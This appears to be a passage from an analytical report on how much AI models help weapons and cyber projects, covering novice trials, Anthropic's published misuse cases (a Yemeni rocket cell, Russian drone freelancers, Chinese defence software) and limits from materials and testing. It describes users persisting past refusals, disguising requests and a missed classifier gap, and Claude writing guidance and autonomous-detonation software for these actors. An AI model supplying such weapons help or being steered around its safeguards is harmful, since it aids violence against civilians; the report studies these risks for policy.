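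The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in a series. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped beginners more by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue than by helping steadily throughout. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times.

Better models soon made the trial out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with AI chatbots had mostly failed when given eight hours. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that didn't draw on any real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when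 a process got stuck.

This second study had no control group, but the first trial provides a baseline, since almost nobody without AI could complete the harder challenges. If an agent can now complete them with almost no human help, it gives anyone who can install it almost all the ability they need to complete them. In that case, testing the model comes close to measuring uplift. However, the targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that real systems may have defenders who also use AI. The reasoning also doesn't apply to laboratory work, where the agent still needs a person to do the physical tasks.

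### Models that change during the trial

Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Its organisers gave participants two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Researchers can't fully avoid the problems that new releases cause. If they keep to one set of models, the result applies to models that people have stopped using. If they add new ones, participants use different tools in different weeks, and nobody can say which tool the result applies to. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described the same dilemma.

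No published laboratory trial with novices appears to have used models released in 2026. The trial organiser who wrote for METR proposes running a new trial about every six months. Developers would keep using quick automated tests between trials, and the trial results would show how far to trust those tests. The organiser recognises that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do with open-weight models.

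### Volunteers and real actors

Participants with AI in the Active Site trial varied widely in how much they used it, and 40% never uploaded a picture, which a model might have used to spot a problem. That suggests four hours of training was too little. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind would probably not have helped much, but more skilful use might have. People have also become more familiar with AI since 2025, so the same models might help novices more today.

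The volunteers differed from real actors in other ways, and these don't all bias the result in the same direction. They had 156 hours, worked alone and were not allowed to study between sessions, whereas a determined group could work for years and share out the tasks. But Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real group would have to obtain for itself. Half of them were studying biological subjects, so they may have been better prepared than many low-resource actors, and their models had no safety classifiers to get past. Most of these differences affected both groups in the trial, so they change the measured uplift only if they make AI more or less useful, which nobody has tested.

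Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend first describing the actor explicitly, then choosing the task, equipment and time limit to match. This would help in studying low-resource actors, who at least resemble people researchers can recruit.

### State programmes and experts

Researchers could not run a controlled trial on state weapons programmes. There are far too few states, no government would let random assignment decide whether its weapons engineers may use AI, and none would publish the results. States also watch and copy one another's programmes, so those without AI would soon benefit from what others had learned with it. A programme may last a decade, and AI models would change many times before anyone could compare results.

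Researchers could randomise smaller units, such as teams of engineers in a civilian company. That would measure how much faster such teams write software with AI, but not how much sooner a missile would be ready, because the lack of an engine might still delay the programme.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because AI may help trained people more. A trained person can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, while a novice may follow bad advice for a week. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason why novices gained so little in their trial while other researchers report that scientists have worked successfully with AI. An expert also starts closer to success, so a modest gain could be enough to complete a dangerous project. In the hacking competition, the best teams seemed to benefit most from agents, which fits this view.

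Testing novices is reasonable because they far outnumber experts and developers' thresholds for biological weapons explicitly refer to them, so the trials inform a decision that companies have to make. The Active Site trial also measured what novices could achieve in a laboratory without AI, partly settling a question on which experts had disagreed widely. It is unclear whether experts gain more from AI than novices do. RAND's estimates are weak evidence of the opposite, and the competition let teams choose their own tools.

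A model may help an expert a great deal if they are short of time or have a gap in a neighbouring discipline, but it may add little if they lack access to materials or face a question that nobody has answered. Novice trials can't distinguish these cases, so the objection is right that their scope is limited, although it doesn't show that experts gain more than novices.

Trials with experts would be needed to measure how much AI helps them, but the METR post predicts that these would be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and work with dangerous applications needs more oversight. Even if all the world-leading specialists described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold volunteered, there might be too few of them to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Researchers would have to learn more from each person, for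 instance by giving every expert several harmless problems, some with AI and some without, and measuring progress on each one.

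## What real weapons projects show about AI's contribution

Few weapons engineers would volunteer for a trial, but some use commercial AI models. A company that investigates such a customer can see from their conversations what they asked for and what the model wrote. Misuse investigations therefore cover skilled people and active projects that trials can't. They can establish that a model did a particular task, but it is harder to tell how much difference this made to the project.

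### What a provider can see

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically pieced together secret weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 misuse report that a model's provider can now detect some of this work itself. The two kinds of evidence complement each other. Investigators can learn from a rocket's wreckage what its makers built, but probably not who wrote its software or how long that took. A provider can read the engineers' drafts and error messages, but can't visit their workshop and may know nothing about what they do with other tools.

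An investigation shows part of what an actor did with AI, but not what the actor would have done without it. Investigators have to estimate that from what they know about the actor. In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. But Anthropic's accounts of the weapons cases don't estimate how long the same work would have taken without Claude.

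The share of the work a model did is a poor substitute for comparing the project with how it would have gone without the model. If Claude writes 90% of the code for a drone, but an employee could have written the same code by the same date, Claude has not improved the drone or sped up its development, although it may have saved the employer a salary. If Claude writes only 5% of the code but fixes a fault that nobody on the team could find, the project may depend on that fix.

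### The V diagram and the readiness scale

Anthropic uses two engineering tools to describe where a model helped and how far a project got. One of them, the systems-engineering V, is a V-shaped diagram of a project. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of each part. At the bottom, engineers make the parts. The right arm runs up through tests of single parts, then of parts working together, and then of the whole system against its requirements. If a model helps only on the left arm, the result may be an impressive design that nobody has tested.

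Technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA devised in the 1970s, describe how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Levels | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The basic principle holds, and experiments support the concept |
| 4–5 | The components work together in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions |
| 6–7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, then in the setting where people will use it |
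| 8–9 | The finished system passes its tests, then works in actual use |

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its own computer vision at technology readiness levels 6 to 9, a range that runs from a prototype to equipment in service. The rating may be too high, because armed forces have reasons to overstate their own progress.

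Anthropic applies the V to a rocket project in Yemen and a drone project in Russia, and also rates the Russian systems by TRL. For Chinese software for use against air defences, it instead uses the joint targeting cycle, a military procedure for choosing and attacking targets. This shows which steps the software was meant to serve, but not whether it was any good.

Neither the V nor the TRL scale measures uplift, because a drone is rated at the same level whether a model or a person wrote its software. Uplift would be the difference between the level a team reached with AI and the level it would have reached by the same date without it. Even that difference would be hard to interpret, because the levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. Going from 2 to 4 might take a few weeks of programming, while going from 6 to 8 might take years of test flights.

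A weapon's software can also be more mature than the weapon. Guidance code might pass every simulated test even if its rocket has never flown, and a weapon is no readier than its least ready essential part. An AI provider sees mostly the software, so it may overestimate the project's progress. But it can also miss a successful test that the engineers never mention to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the overall programme in Yemen.

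### Four attempts to develop weapons

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons. Two concern procurement and intelligence gathering. In the other four, people used Claude to develop a weapon or software for one.

| Actor | System | Claude's work | Furthest stage in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guided rocket, with plans for larger missiles | Wrote and reviewed guidance software | A test launch that appears to have failed |
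| Freelancers in Russia | Swarm of attack drones | Wrote and tested the core software | Simulation, and tests on real circuit boards |
| A defence researcher in China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Built the suite, including its interface | Version 12, with simulated scenarios |
| A person associated with a Chinese manufacturer | Anti-torpedo system | Drafted the specification and proposal, and wrote parts of the software | Documents, partial software and a test plan |

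The Yemeni project is the only one of the four with a reported launch. Anthropic says that the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members managed several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. After the rocket test appeared to fail, they asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

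The cell was also working on a ballistic missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 km and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Both goals are far beyond anything the cell is known to have achieved. Anyone can name such goals in a conversation with a model, so they are better evidence of what the cell wanted than of what Claude could provide.

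The failed launch is only weak evidence that Claude's help was of little use. A rocket can fail because of its motor or a loose connector, and experienced programmes have failed launches too. Anthropic doesn't report a cause. Still, the launch gives some reason to doubt the claim, in Anthropic's publication on its drone tests, that real actors are "successfully" using models for this kind of work. In Yemen, the claim is fair if success means getting software written, but the only flight test of that software that Anthropic knows of failed.

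The cell will probably keep some of its gain without access to Claude. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that run offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

The Russian project moved quickly. According to Anthropic, the freelancers began in mid-May 2026, and its report covers activity that it disrupted by August. In three and a half months at most, a small team produced software to coordinate drones, guide them to targets and order detonation without a human decision, and loaded some of the code onto real electronic boards. That doesn't show that the planned autonomous swarm would fly, and Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* notes that it is unclear whether the team tested any of the software in the field.

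A similar team without AI might also have finished in about three and a half months. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a recurring pattern in which civilian engineers and volunteers experiment at the "garage" level, and the state then finances and mass-produces the designs that work in battle. Small Russian teams can evidently develop useful drones, although some of those teams may have used AI as well. The freelancers were also working programmers, and eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them contained only ordinary freelance work. Claude probably let them work faster or cover more specialities than a team of that size normally could, but nobody knows whether it saved them two weeks or a year.

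The two Chinese projects produced mostly software and documents, and the main unknown is how good these were. The air-defence suite had about 16 modules, and partway through, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Such a program can have a polished interface and rank targets even if its model of radar is badly wrong. Anthropic warns that its counts of the weapon systems mentioned in the conversations reflect the researcher's focus, not the capabilities achieved. The researcher had also connected the suite to a second AI model on an internal network. The records of the Claude conversations may therefore leave out part of the work, and the suite could still have a model to use after the ban.

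In the anti-torpedo case, Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages over many drafts, and criticised the drafts in the role of a hostile expert. Anthropic concludes that this shortened the work on certification and compliance documents and sped up the usual human review, but it gives no times for comparison and doesn't report that any customer approved the proposal.

This help with paperwork matters because a defence manufacturer can't sell a system to a navy without a specification, a test plan and many compliance documents, and skilled engineers spend much of their time writing them. A small armed group has no use for a 200-page acquisition proposal. The help is therefore a fairly pure case of amplification, and a test that scored only whether a model can design a weapon would not measure it.

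### Help for people who already had hardware

Anthropic observes that in all four cases, the actors used Claude to build and refine software for hardware they already understood and could get. The evidence therefore applies to people who had a rocket, drone electronics or a place in the defence industry before they used Claude. Claude supplied a skill that was scarce in their projects or did more of the work they could already do themselves.

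The cases therefore support the claim that models can replace some engineers, but they provide little evidence about groups that start with nothing. The Chinese cases fit Anthropic's forecast that AI would give states extra capacity reasonably well. None of the four cases is a good example of a low-resource group gaining new expertise. The freelancers came closest in size, but they were specialists, and they claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify. A cell that can build and launch a rocket is also not an ordinary group of amateurs, even if it lacked programmers.

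The Yemeni cell could still be a case of enablement, if it could not have produced the guidance software any other way. But it might have hired an engineer, asked an ally for help or spent longer adapting the open-source flight software it was already using. An investigator who sees Claude doing an engineer's job can't tell from that alone whether an engineer was unavailable, too expensive or merely slower.

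These cases include no beginners, but that doesn't show that models fail to help them. Perhaps few beginners try. Claude may refuse those who state their aims plainly, and others may give up before they produce anything notable enough for a threat report.

### A reporter's attempt to build a drone

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, freelance reporter Matt Smith describes spending months trying to build an autonomous drone with the help of four popular chatbots. He had covered business and the environment for much of his career and says his computer skills are rudimentary. The drone was for a documentary and was meant to drop chalk instead of a weapon.

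Smith got stuck on the physical work. The kit he wanted was out of stock, and another he ordered from China never arrived, so he bought separate parts and learned to solder. Wiring diagrams were wrong or didn't exist. He once put one of about a dozen wires in the wrong place, and the chatbots couldn't identify the mistake. He eventually hired a young man who knew circuitry, took advice from drone experts in Africa and South Asia, and then paid a local expert to interpret some of that advice.

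The programming went much faster. With a chatbot's help, Smith took one day to get a small onboard computer to recognise a type of moving object, track it, and signal a motor to release the payload. This fits Anthropic's cases, where Claude mostly contributed software. But Smith doesn't report that the tracking software guided the drone in flight, so he had a ground demonstration rather than a working system.

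After several crashes, he managed to fly the drone by remote control. In late July 2026 it made one autonomous flight, along a route stored in its computer. It shot up hundreds of feet, followed the route accurately and came back to within a few feet of where it had started, but the drone hit the ground at full speed because its instructions didn't handle altitude properly.

A single failure is compatible with almost any success rate. Even if 95% of such attempts succeeded, one reporter in twenty would fail. No second reporter tried the project without chatbots, so Smith's account can't show whether the models sped him up, slowed him down or did both. Hobbyists build drones that follow GPS routes without any AI, and Holder, the drone engineer, would probably say the tracking code was also achievable without it. The hired helpers make the result even harder to interpret, because it reflects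 what a beginner can do with both chatbots and several paid experts.

Smith also differed from a determined attacker. He was making a film, he had one drone, and the film could still serve its purpose if a crash ended the project. A more persistent person might have corrected the altitude error and flown again the next week. Smith's account is more credible because he set out to show that almost anyone could have such a weapon, but reported that he couldn't build one.

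His account is still useful because it describes where a beginner loses time. An engineer could use it to design a proper trial that scores assembly, wiring, programming and flight separately. Without such a trial, it is mainly evidence against the claim that today's chatbots make building a drone easy for everybody.

### "Primarily clerical" help in biology

Anthropic comes closest to measuring uplift in one of its biology cases. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on avian influenza and exchanged thousands of messages with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Its safety classifiers had prevented the researcher from using more capable models for this work.

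The word "clerical" probably understates this help. Typing up results is clerical, but suggesting and designing studies is normally a scientist's job. Anthropic seems to mean that the models' work on these tasks added little to what the researcher could already do. That judgement depends on what the researcher could do without the models, which nobody tested.

The estimate also relies partly on what Anthropic already believed about the two models, which its tests had rated well below expert level. This is a sensible way to interpret an ambiguous record, but it means the case isn't independent evidence that the tests were right.

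In another case, someone used a newer model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox, and it included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The speed doesn't show whether the science was sound or whether the applicant could have written a better application in a week.

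In addition to its chosen examples, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. A count like this is probably more informative than a case study because it gives some idea of how common worrying work is among the users Anthropic can identify.

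### How the choice of cases affects the evidence

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel examples of misuse it has found, not typical ones. Selecting cases this way is reasonable for a warning to governments and other developers, but it means the cases can't show how often a model makes a large contribution to a weapons project.

An invented example shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Suppose 1,000 groups use a model for weapons work, and it makes a large contribution to 50 of their projects, or 5%. Those 50 projects produce long, distinctive sessions, so investigators find 40% of them but only 4% of the rest. That gives them 20 projects with a large contribution and 38 without, so about a third of the projects they find had a large contribution, compared with 5% of all projects. If they publish only the four most striking cases, the model will probably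 have made a large contribution to all four.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often suggest an unsophisticated user, and that more capable people can make their work look harmless. If so, investigators may be missing some of the projects in which a model helped most. They can also miss misuse when a monitoring system fails. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't noticed at the time.

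Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, a sample large enough to show which kinds of help are common. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and has no comparison group, so a similar study of weapons work would reduce the problem of hand-picked cases but would not measure uplift.

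### Who the actors were, and who is reporting

Uncertain attribution makes uplift harder to estimate, because the baseline depends on who the actor is. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) attributes the rocket project to rebels in its headline. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't say whether the cell belonged to it. The cell's conversations with Claude are consistent with both possibilities. Claude may have added little if the cell belonged to the movement and could call on experienced missile engineers, or a great deal if it was an independent workshop.

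Anthropic is cautious about saying who was behind some of the projects. It calls the Russian team "likely" freelance and says it can't attribute the anti-torpedo project to a specific entity. It connects the air-defence researcher to Chinese institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, based on account data and flagged content that outsiders can't examine.

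News coverage has added little independent evidence because it largely repeats Anthropic's account. AsiaOne presents the cases as allegations by Anthropic. It reports that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the report and objected to smears, while the Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions. The Insider, which specialises in Russia, also relies on Anthropic's account of the drone team in *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

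The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes an outside expert on the biology cases, Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense. He wants to restrict such capable tools to trusted researchers, and Anthropic recommends much the same. His experience gives the recommendation some weight, but his agreement on policy does not verify the facts of the cases.

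An earlier Anthropic report, from November 2025, met with more resistance. It described a hacking campaign that Claude had largely automated. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers accepted that AI speeds up some tasks, but doubted that agents made attacks much more effective than decades-old hacking tools did. They also doubted that agents could complete a series of steps without human input. That second doubt now looks much weaker, because Claude Code completed RAND's simulated attacks with very little help a few months later. The comparison with older tools concerns the baseline for measuring uplift, and it applies equally to the weapons cases. If the Yemeni cell could have achieved most of its results with existing open-source software, Claude's uplift was smaller than its share of the work suggests.

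Anthropic has commercial and political interests in how readers interpret these cases. According to the broadcaster WDBO, its report appeared while the company was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. Such a report can show investors and regulators that the company is vigilant and advertise how capable its models are. But it also contains an embarrassing admission that Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni cell's requests, which a company concerned only with its image might have left out.

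The political interest is easier to see. In its publication on the drone tests, Anthropic argues for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and for urgent research on making open-weight models safer. Three of Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases come from China, which US chip controls are meant to restrain and which produces many of the leading open-weight models. That is a reason to want somebody else to choose the cases, or at least to see how many others Anthropic considered, though it is no reason to think that Anthropic invented anything. The government and industry partners that received Anthropic's findings may be able to check some of them against other intelligence.

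## How materials, manufacturing and testing limit the gain

In the weapons cases Anthropic published, Claude wrote software and documents, while the actors had to supply the hardware. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now", even as models make engineering expertise less scarce. How much an actor gains from more available expertise therefore depends on how much of the project a model can do.

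### The speed-up formula

Some tasks in a weapons programme can't begin until others have finished. The longest chain of such tasks, called the critical path, determines how long the whole programme takes. Let *s* be the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, and *k* the factor by which it does so. If the remaining work takes as long as before, the programme runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

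Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. In a ten-year programme where writing software takes up three years of the critical path, *s* is 0.3. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the software takes less than four months and the whole programme takes 7.3 years, which is about 1.37 times as fast. Even if a model could write the software instantly, the programme would still take seven years, or 1.43 times as fast.

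| Share of the critical path that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The share is easy to get wrong because it is a share of the time on the critical path, not of staff or budget. If some engineers spend a year on software while others spend two years on an engine, faster programming won't make the first flight happen any sooner.

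The critical path can also change once AI speeds up part of it. In a hypothetical project, the software takes 12 months, the engine is developed in parallel over 10 months, and testing the whole system then takes 18 months. The critical path is 30 months long, and software accounts for 40% of it. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the formula gives a total of 19.2 months. But testing still can't start until the engine is ready at 10 months, so the project takes 28 months. The actual speed-up is about 1.07, compared with 1.56 from the formula.

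Scarce inputs limit how many weapons a group or state can make, as well as how quickly it can develop them. A workshop that can make guidance units for 30 drones a month and get motors for 40 will produce 30 drones a month. If AI helps it make 300 guidance units a month, its output rises only to 40 drones.

The formula describes amplification better than enablement, because an actor who could never have written the software without a model has no completion time without one to use as a comparison. The model removes one obstacle for such an actor, but the project succeeds only if the actor can also get past the others.

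### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A language model can't produce this material, and a state needs a large industrial plant to make it. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, calls acquiring and processing the material the fundamental challenge.

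The US government once tested how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon, setting aside the difficulty of getting the material. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory hired two physicists with recent doctorates, and a third took part later. Their task was to produce "a credible weapon design" with computer support but only public information. The Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever unknown country might be next to build a bomb, took about three years. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, writes that the laboratory's summary report amounted to an official statement that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapon design.

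But the physicists only produced a plan, and nobody built or tested the device. In *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003), the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, says they learned that it would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb if somebody had. The Energy Department also removed specific conclusions about how practicable the design was before releasing the experiment's report, so outside readers can't tell how close the "credible" design was to one that could be built.

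The baseline for nuclear design was therefore already high sixty years ago, at least for people with doctorates in physics. A model that gave a similar team a complete design today would save it perhaps three years, and the team would still have no fissile material. A group without physicists might save much more time, but it would probably be even further from having an enrichment plant. The National Security Archive reports the experiment's broader conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The experiment didn't test this, because the physicists never had to obtain or make anything.

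Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which fits the view that design was never the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that material is the main obstacle, since treaties, alliances and lack of interest also stop governments from building a bomb. Bajema and Zarka stress this last point, arguing that many assessments of AI and weapons consider what actors could do but neglect what they want to do.

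Their own study took a year and included interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 experts answered each nuclear question. Most of them agreed that AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data. They expected modest benefits in making non-nuclear parts and doubted it would help much with the most sensitive ones. Bajema and Zarka sum up the whole survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", with the largest gains going to actors who already have expertise and resources.

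These are expert opinions, mostly from the United States and its allies. The Vienna Center released the study in January 2026, but its cover is dated September 2025, so the experts were judging earlier models. Progress since then weakens some of the study's arguments, such as the claim that chatbots give unreliable answers. It hardly affects the argument about fissile material, which is not about the quality of the models.

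Biological and chemical weapons depend less on specialized facilities, because ordinary laboratories and factories use much of the same equipment. Bajema and Zarka still find large obstacles in producing agents at scale, keeping them effective and gaining the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. They expect AI to help mid-level biological actors most, meaning scientists who know their field but not how to make weapons.

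### Missiles and small drones

A missile needs a motor, precise components and somewhere to fire it, and most test flights destroy the missile. A team that can write better guidance code still has to build another missile to test the code.

A weapon can take many years to enter service after its first test. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the example of THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The army's contractor began work in 1992 and started testing in 1995, but the first system entered service only in 2008. If AI had done all the work before the first test instantly, the programme would have taken 13 years instead of 16, a speed-up of about 1.23 times.

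That estimate may be too low, because engineers spent part of those 13 years on redesigns, which a model might also have sped up. The manufacturer blamed the failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. Using a model to catch mistakes early might therefore have saved years of testing, but using it only to finish drafts sooner might have led to even more failures.

Steckler also cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 15% of the development cost of guided weapons and 21% for fixed-wing aircraft. These figures don't fit the speed-up formula, which needs shares of time, because testing can take up a small part of the budget and still delay everything else. The navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later, but needed six more years of development and assessment before the navy could use it.

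Materials limit small drones much less, because their makers can buy most of the parts from commercial suppliers. Steckler reports that most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, and that one Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance modules for $300 each. Ukraine can also now test and approve an unmanned system in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years before 2022. One soldier told Steckler that they simply stop using a system if something goes wrong.

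When tests are short and anyone can order the parts, software can make up much more of the critical path. If it makes up 60%, doing the software work ten times faster more than doubles the pace of the project. Anthropic's forecast of new abilities for low-resource groups is more plausible for this kind of weapon than for the other two. Hardware can still cause delays, as it did for the reporter whose drone kit was out of stock.

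Materials become a limit again when an actor wants drones in large numbers. A finished program can be copied freely onto ten thousand drones, but every drone needs its own motors and battery. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. According to Steckler, Chinese drones make up more than 80% of the world market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer claimed that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. The manufacturer has an interest in those rules, so the figure may be exaggerated, but Ukraine hasn't managed to do without Chinese parts either.

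### Organisational limits

A rich state can pay for parts and factories and still be slow to use them. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to AI-enabled drones in the US military into eight kinds: unsolved technical problems, cultural resistance, bureaucracy, politics, weak industrial capacity, testing, fitting new equipment into existing units, and the time that human oversight takes. He bases this on his own service and interviews with officials, companies, academics and members of Ukraine's armed forces.

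His clearest example is the Replicator Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were of a type that costs about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on the initiative blamed bureaucracy. For example, it had no budget of its own, and separate offices managed the purchase of one drone's aircraft and its munition. Steckler adds that the officers who chose the drones may have lacked technical expertise. An AI model might have helped with the technical choices, but probably not with the budget.

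Targeting in the US war with Iran may be another case where other steps limited the gain from faster work. Steckler cites an official who said that an older kind of AI had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the two counts are comparable, the military could process more targets than it struck even without Claude, so the fivefold increase can't have led to a fivefold increase in strikes. The average hides the busiest days, though. Steckler credits AI with significantly increasing the speed and scale of the strikes, but says this has not led to strategic success.

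The American experience isn't a good guide to every state. Many of these obstacles exist because the United States has been at peace at home and can take the time to be careful. Steckler expects that an all-out war with an equal opponent would reduce most of them, but some technical and industrial problems would remain, because money and urgency can't create a supply of batteries immediately. The American military can also move quickly sometimes. A firm with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract for a low-cost attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

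Governments can remove organisational limits simply by deciding to, unlike a shortage of fissile material. But removing them has a drawback. Steckler writes that limited early testing left the drone that Replicator later bought unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. A small group has no purchasing committee or testing rules, so it can move faster than a state in this respect. But it also has no factory, and may have nobody experienced enough to notice that the tests were too easy.

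### Can AI loosen the material limits?

The speed-up formula assumes that AI leaves the remaining work unchanged, which may well be wrong. A model might find a supplier the team didn't know about, suggest a substitute for a hard-to-get part, or help a factory waste less material. Better simulations might also reduce the number of physical tests. Anthropic says that finding out whether and how models help actors overcome material constraints is a critical task for future research.

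The potential gain is large. Let *r* be the time that the remaining work takes with AI, as a fraction of what it took before. The speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − s)r + s/k).

In the ten-year programme, where AI makes 30% of the critical path ten times as fast, different values of *r* give these results:

| Change in the remaining work | r | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 0.8 | 1.69 |
| 4.3% shorter | 0.957 | 1.43 |
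| Unchanged | 1 | 1.37 |
| 20% longer | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 39% longer | 1.39 | about 1 |

Shortening the remaining work by just over 4% helps as much as making the software instant. Where materials are the main limit, even a small effect on materials therefore helps more than any further improvement in programming. The last two rows show that if the model's mistakes cause extra failed tests, they can cancel the whole gain.

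There is little evidence that AI has such an effect. Bajema and Zarka suggest that it could make component manufacturing more efficient, help actors find supplies covertly, and, combined with 3D printing, bring some benefit to new nuclear states. They also conclude that AI doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear programme. These findings are compatible if the savings are small compared with the cost of making fissile material, but the study doesn't quantify the savings.

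Anthropic describes two cases in which people used Claude for procurement or supply-chain research. In the first, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for suppliers, write tender documents and draft correspondence. The goods had civilian and military uses and included magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic judges that the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry, but couldn't confirm this for every order. The manager's briefings described some purchases as a way around European trade controls.

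The case is good evidence that AI can take over a purchasing clerk's work. The manager used Claude with other software to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender, and Anthropic says that this completely automated a job that would otherwise have needed extensive manual work. The case doesn't show that Russia obtained more goods. Anthropic mostly writes that the manager "sought" to buy things. The manager described one order as already shipped, but the account doesn't show that the goods arrived or that any factory used them. The only contract Anthropic says the manager secured was to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

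Nobody knows how much the automation shortened the wait for parts. If a buyer spends two weeks finding a supplier and then waits twenty weeks for delivery, cutting the search to one day makes the whole purchase only about 9% faster. If the buyer would never have found a willing supplier otherwise, the gain could be decisive. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which case is closer to the truth, partly because Russia already had an unofficial import trade, which the manager asked Claude to explain.

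In the second case, someone in China who claimed to lead a team of three defence intelligence writers used Claude to study foreign high-power microwave weapons, which can disable drones. The user tried to identify a key component and its supplier from public information, and to work out who owned the companies involved. The stated purposes were to copy the weapon, develop defences against it and compare it with Chinese systems. The output was written briefings for senior leaders, including a 23-page report.

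Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude identified the right supplier. Even a correct answer would only have told the user who made the component, without providing one or teaching anyone to manufacture it, although it might have saved Chinese engineers from pursuing the wrong design. The case is therefore closer to AI doing an intelligence analyst's work than to AI changing what a factory can produce.

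Theft may be a faster way to learn about another country's hardware. Anthropic's report also describes a hacking group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used AI throughout its operations. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and recovered its list of parts and suppliers within several days. This gave the hackers new technical information, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone built a copy.

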